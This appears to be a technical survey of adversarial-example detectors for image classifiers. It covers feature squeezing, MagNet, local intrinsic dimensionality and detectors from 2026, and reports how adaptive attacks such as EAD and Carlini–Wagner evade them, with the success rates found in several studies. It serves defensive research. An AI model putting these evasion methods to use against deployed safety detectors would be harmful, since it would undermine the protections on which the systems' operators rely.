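Feature squeezing simplifies a picture and checks whether the classifier's output changes. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels, and others smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels. For each squeezer, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. It rejects the picture if the largest of these totals exceeds a threshold, which is set so that at most 5% of ordinary pictures are rejected.

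Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked this detector with 100 pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For EAD, they set β to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. They started from κ = 10, the value used in the original tests of feature squeezing, and raised it. The table gives the success rates, with average L2 distortion in brackets for the untargeted attacks. The "least likely" columns are for attacks that target the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability.

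| Dataset and κ | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | EAD, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, least likely | EAD, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0% (1.96) | 24% (2.29) | 0% | 7% |
| MNIST, 20 | 15% (2.47) | 80% (2.77) | 24% | 78% |
| MNIST, 30 | 64% (3.02) | 95% (3.26) | 91% | 93% |
| MNIST, 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (3.80) | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32% (0.27) | 46% (0.38) | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78% (0.71) | 78% (0.88) | 6% | 23% |
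| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96% (1.42) | 94% (1.55) | 94% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (2.67) | 100% | 100% |

Confidence matters most here. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no L1 penalty, yet its untargeted success on MNIST rises from 0% to 87% as κ goes from 10 to 40. EAD's lead is large at low κ and nearly gone at high κ. Sharma and Chen write that EAD did better in all cases, but at κ = 50 on CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly ahead. (With 100 pictures, a gap of two to four points could easily be chance.)

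EAD's examples also have more L2 distortion at most values of κ, so a comparison at equal distortion is fairer. On MNIST, EAD succeeded 80% of the time at an L2 distortion of 2.77. Linear interpolation between the Carlini–Wagner results gives about 41% at that distortion, so EAD still has an advantage. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 43% for Carlini–Wagner where EAD has 46%, and 82% where EAD has 78%. EAD's only benefit on CIFAR-10 is lower L1 distortion. The smaller β used on CIFAR-10 may be why the datasets differ, but Sharma and Chen didn't vary β. EAD's different solver could also explain some of its lead on MNIST.

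### Why a detector can miss confident examples

With κ = 0, the wrong class leads by so little that almost any disturbance of the picture changes the label back. Suppose there are two classes and squeezing lowers the wrong class's logit lead by 2. If an example starts with a lead of 0.2, the lead falls to −1.8 and the wrong class's probability falls from 55% to 14%, so the two probabilities change by a total of 0.82. If it starts with a lead of 5, the lead falls to 3 and the probability falls only from 99.3% to 95.3%. The total change is then 0.08, the same as for an ordinary picture with that lead, so a threshold that easily catches the first example misses the second.

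A detector can also catch an adversarial example because the classifier is too confident about it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that most standard attacks produce examples that are unusual in one of two ways. Minimum-norm examples are abnormally close to the decision boundary, while the classifier is abnormally confident about PGD examples. An attacker can avoid both by aiming for the confidence the classifier has on an ordinary picture.

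### MagNet

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, relies on autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Meng and Chen train the autoencoders only on ordinary pictures, so these networks should reconstruct ordinary pictures well and unusual ones badly.

MagNet uses its reconstruction of a picture twice. The detector rejects the picture if the two differ too much or, in some versions, if the classifier's probabilities for them differ too much. If the picture passes, the "reformer" gives the classifier the reconstruction instead, which may remove a small perturbation. An attack therefore has to get past the detector and still fool the classifier after the reconstruction.

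In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built untargeted examples on the undefended classifier, using 1,000 images per dataset. At its best κ, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against MagNet 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. EAD with β = 0.1 succeeded 90% and 80% of the time, respectively. Hsu and colleagues report both attacks' success rates at each κ, also with β = 0.1 and using the EN rule.

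| κ | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 21.9% | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 88.3% | 49.7% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 87.9% | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 37.1% | 61.6% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 66.9% | 27.7% | 54.7% |

Against MagNet, unlike against feature squeezing, the attacks' success rate falls again at high κ. Lu and colleagues explain that MagNet's reformer corrects small perturbations and its detector catches large ones, but neither works well on those in between. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 80, MagNet stopped 97% of the Carlini–Wagner examples and 90% of the EAD examples.

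EAD is far ahead at every κ on MNIST, so higher confidence can't explain its lead. Larger perturbations can't easily explain it either. At κ = 15, EAD's examples have nearly twice the L2 distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack's (2.8 against 1.5), but the Carlini–Wagner attack does worse when it makes larger changes to reach a higher κ.

That leaves the L1 penalty and the solver. Lu and colleagues also varied β, which helps separate their effects. The table gives EAD's highest success rate on MNIST over all values of κ, using the EN rule. The stronger versions of MagNet also compare the classifier's probabilities, and the last version has autoencoders with 256 filters per layer instead of 3.

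| β | Default MagNet | With probability comparison | With comparison and more filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.2% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 65.1% |

Every row uses the same solver, and raising β increases EAD's success rate against the strongest version of MagNet from 1.9% to 65.1%. This is the best evidence so far that the L1 penalty itself helps examples pass a detector, but the penalty has to be strong. With the usual code and a step size of 0.01, a β of 0.1 corresponds to an effective L1 weight of 10 at the start of a run. At the β of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues normally use, the strongest MagNet stopped nearly all examples under the EN rule, while 14.1% got through under the L1 rule.

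To test whether MagNet was weak against L1 attacks because its autoencoders learn by minimising squared error, Lu and colleagues retrained them with absolute error, but EAD still evaded MagNet. Using more filters made MagNet better at stopping Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 but worse at stopping EAD examples at β = 0.1, whose success rate rose from 78.6% to 91.5%.

Two things weaken these results. Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the strength that Meng and Chen reported, so the original may have been harder to evade. Also, most of their L1 figures for EAD on MNIST are smaller than the L2 distortions of the same examples, which is impossible for ordinary L1 distortions. The L1 figures must use some other scale, so they can't be compared with the L1 distortions in other studies.

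### Adding mutual information to MagNet

Hsu and colleagues tried to strengthen MagNet with a detector based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the quantities are the classifier's predictions for a picture and for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Knowing one prediction should greatly reduce uncertainty about the other for an ordinary picture, but less so for an adversarial example.

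Calculating this directly from a neural network is difficult, so Hsu and colleagues train a generator that redraws a picture as a chosen class. For example, it can redraw a handwritten 4 as a 9 in the same style. They estimate the probabilities they need from how the classifier labels the redrawn pictures, then divide the mutual information by the total uncertainty in both predictions. Their formula gives a high value when the predictions share a lot of information, but they treat a high value as suspicious, so one of the two is probably reversed. They set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

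At κ = 15 on MNIST, the new detector reduced EAD's success rate under the EN rule from 90.3% to 58.2%, a drop of about 32 points. An attacker can choose κ, however, and EAD's best rate against the strengthened MagNet was 67.1%, at κ = 30. The drop is then about 23 points, smaller than the fixed-κ improvement of the kind Hsu and colleagues emphasise. The best rate for Carlini–Wagner fell from 10.0% to 4.2%.

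The detector added little protection on CIFAR-10. It lowered EAD's best success rate from 73.6% to 70.9% and Carlini–Wagner's from 52.0% to 48.7%. Hsu and colleagues think the generator may be the cause, since it produced much worse images for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. On both datasets, EAD still succeeded clearly more often than Carlini–Wagner at equal κ, which again suggests that confidence doesn't explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues didn't vary β, so their results don't show whether the penalty or the solver is responsible.

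### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed a detector in 2018 that looks at how a picture's neighbours are spread out inside the network. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane, it multiplies that number by four. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates the dimension from this growth:

LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)],

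where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₖ is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, the estimate is 1.7. With distances of 1, √2, √3 and 2, as on a plane, it is 3.4. So few neighbours make both estimates too high, but the second is correctly twice the first. The detector computes LID from the activations in each layer of the classifier and learns which combinations of values are typical of adversarial examples.

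Ma and colleagues trained the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector on Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0. Athalye and colleagues showed that high-confidence examples evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether better training would fix this. They trained a separate detector for each attack and each κ, so each detector was tested on the same kind of example it was trained on. They used β = 0.1 for EAD. The table gives the detection rates for untargeted attacks, with the EN rule for EAD.

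| κ | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 42.9% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 60.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.3% | 48.9% | 45.6% |

Retraining didn't restore the high detection rate, so a mismatch between training and attack is only part of the problem. Confident examples also seem harder to tell from ordinary pictures by their LID. Training one detector on all five values of κ didn't help either. It caught 44.6% of the κ = 0 Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, half as many as the detector trained only on those examples.

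Lu and colleagues conclude that LID is much less effective against EAD. Their results support this only on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0. The two attacks evade LID about equally well on CIFAR-10 from κ = 20 and on MNIST at every κ. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate, so its detection rates can be used to compare the attacks but not to judge the detector.

A second experiment used examples built on a different network, so they had to transfer as well as pass the detector. On MNIST at κ = 20, 48% of EAD's examples did both, compared with 29% of Carlini–Wagner's. The detector caught about the same share of each (36% and 35%), so EAD was ahead because more of its examples fooled the second classifier, not because they were better at evading detection.

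### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their own L2 attack unchanged. For the adaptive tests, they added the detector's output to the attack's loss, so that the attack had to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table covers six of the ten, all with targeted attacks. The dropout detector classifies the picture many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The density detector compares the last hidden layer's output with its outputs for training pictures of the same class. Blurring tries to correct the label, so it isn't strictly a detector.

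| Method | Dataset | Unaware attack | Mean L2 distortion, undefended | Mean L2 distortion, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra class for adversarial pictures | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| second network that sees the picture | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| second network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| density of the last hidden layer | MNIST | detected (no rate given) | 2.05 | 3.81 |
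| disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| blurring before classification | MNIST | 80% corrected | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The adaptive attacks succeeded against every detector, and where Carlini and Wagner give a success rate, it is at or near 100%. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed even against the attack designed without knowledge of the detector. The developers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. The detector that uses the network's inner layers, for instance, caught 99% of the examples made with that method.

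Some detectors relied on quirks of one dataset. One used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. On MNIST, adversarial examples differed from real digits in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly brighter in adversarial ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared. The density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs.

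Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the network with an extra class, each on half the data, and attacked one with examples built on the other. This transfer attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the defence, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3 with it and 5.1 without it.

The dropout detector held up best. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector looked fairly robust because it still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then found that the loss in their attack was hard to optimise, changed it, and succeeded 98% of the time.

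### How to test a defence

By 2020 most developers of defences ran adaptive attacks against them, but Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often weak. They chose thirteen published defences, including several with detectors, and got around all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams that developed the defences replied and confirmed the results.

One detector adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the logits change more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their own adaptive attack made the examples resistant to noise but also made the classifier unusually confident, which let the detector catch them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made examples whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, which reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the detector's false-positive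 rate.

A detector built from adversarially trained networks, one per class, did better. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the new attacks reduced one version's accuracy from 30% to 11% and the other's from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger attacks were unlikely to reduce these figures much further, but even 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

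They recommend designing a new attack for each defence, keeping it as simple as possible, and checking that improving the loss makes the attack more successful. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence isn't enough, since a developer can always build a weak defence that stops that particular attack. They would move attacks that are unaware of the defence to an appendix. If an adaptive attack does no better than an unaware one, they suspect the adaptive attack is faulty. Automated tests such as AutoAttack can't replace this work, and many detectors don't fit their format.

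By this standard, none of the four EAD studies measures how secure a detector is. They can only show that a detector fails.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Developers often assume that noticing an attack is easier than classifying the picture correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is small if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a detector works for every change up to a distance ε, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels the original and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy. Then anyone can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

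1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds a picture, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it gives a way to check whether a claim is believable.

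Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The LID detector's results on MNIST, for example, imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 2.1, but the best existing classifier reached 72%. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet imply at least 67% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best existing classifier.

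One could object that Tramèr treats these developers' results as claims about every attack, when many of them tested only fixed attacks. He acknowledges this, and his argument doesn't refute a developer who claims only to stop certain known attacks. A very slow classifier might also be much more robust than current ones, though Tramèr doubts it, since the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of training data than by a shortage of computing power.

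### What evasion costs the attacker

Even when an attack evades a detector, the detector may still reduce the threat by forcing the attacker to make a much larger change. This argument is stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, evading the density detector raised the mean L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, and Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice changes of this size. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector took about five times as much distortion, but Carlini and Wagner still couldn't see the change. Its L2 distortion was 1.1, which is only about five levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly.

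*Feature Squeezing* (2017) makes the same argument. It describes an adaptive attack on MNIST against a version of feature squeezing with a randomly chosen brightness threshold. The attack succeeded 46.5% of the time for untargeted examples, with an average L2 distortion of 3.63, and many of the digits became unrecognisable. But Sharma and Chen's unaware Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 87% of the time at nearly the same distortion, 3.59. The random threshold may explain some of the gap, since Sharma and Chen attacked the version without it, but the adaptive attack did so much worse that it was probably not a strong test.

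A defender can also accept more false positives, which makes sense where a wrong rejection does little harm, for example if a person can look at the picture again. The accepted false positive rates in these studies range from 0.5% to 5%, and one detector in Tramèr's survey used 20%, so the results are hard to compare. Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers always report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which the newest results show is a demanding standard.

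### Detectors in 2026

Recent papers test against adaptive attacks more often. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a "verifier". Throughout training, they build examples that fool the classifier and confuse the current verifier, and teach the verifier to give these examples their original labels. The system then rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer, with a false-positive rate of 5.1–5.6%.

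They attacked the classifier and verifier together and, for each test, kept 1,000 examples that fooled the classifier. The table gives the share of these that also passed the verifier. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest L2 distortion possible within the L∞ limit of 8/255, assuming the usual image sizes.

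| Dataset | PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 limit 3.0 | Highest L2 within the L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 1.7 |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 1.7 |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 5.2 |

Against L∞ attacks, this is a clear improvement over four older detectors, which let through 97–100% of attacks aimed at their own scores. The claim is also modest enough to pass Tramèr's check, since the best CIFAR-10 classifiers in his survey already had 79% accuracy at half the distance. But more than half of the attacks still get through. When false positives are limited to 1%, the verifier catches 22% of the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

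On the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an L2 limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than those the verifier was trained on, and the verifier fails almost completely. On STL-10, the same limit allows smaller changes than those in training, and the verifier does better against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. The failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN may therefore come from the size of the changes as much as from the norm. Testing several L2 limits would settle the question, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't do so.

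Nearly all of the benefit comes from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of the L∞ examples passed on CIFAR-10. The method's other main idea, making the training examples imitate the target class's typical activations inside the network, hurt detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left it out, the share that passed on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

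In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) move a trained detector to a new classifier and report a higher AUC under adaptive attacks than from training a new detector from scratch. *USAD* (2026), a statistical test that compares groups of pictures, is also tested against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies detection to vision-language models, with a false-positive target of 2%. It also tests the detector on unfamiliar attacks, but these are easier to stop than attacks built to evade it.

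Stateful detectors record earlier queries and look for the long series of similar images that an attacker sends when probing a model from outside. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS got past its detector only by adding substantial noise. These detectors offer little protection against transferred examples, since an attacker who builds an example on their own model may need to send it only once.

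Detection therefore makes some attacks harder but doesn't reliably stop an informed attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. The evidence on L1 attacks is also incomplete. Carlini and Wagner used only L2 attacks on the ten detectors, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their verifier only on L∞ and L2 attacks, so nobody knows whether EAD's advantage over MagNet would extend to a detector trained on adaptive attacks.
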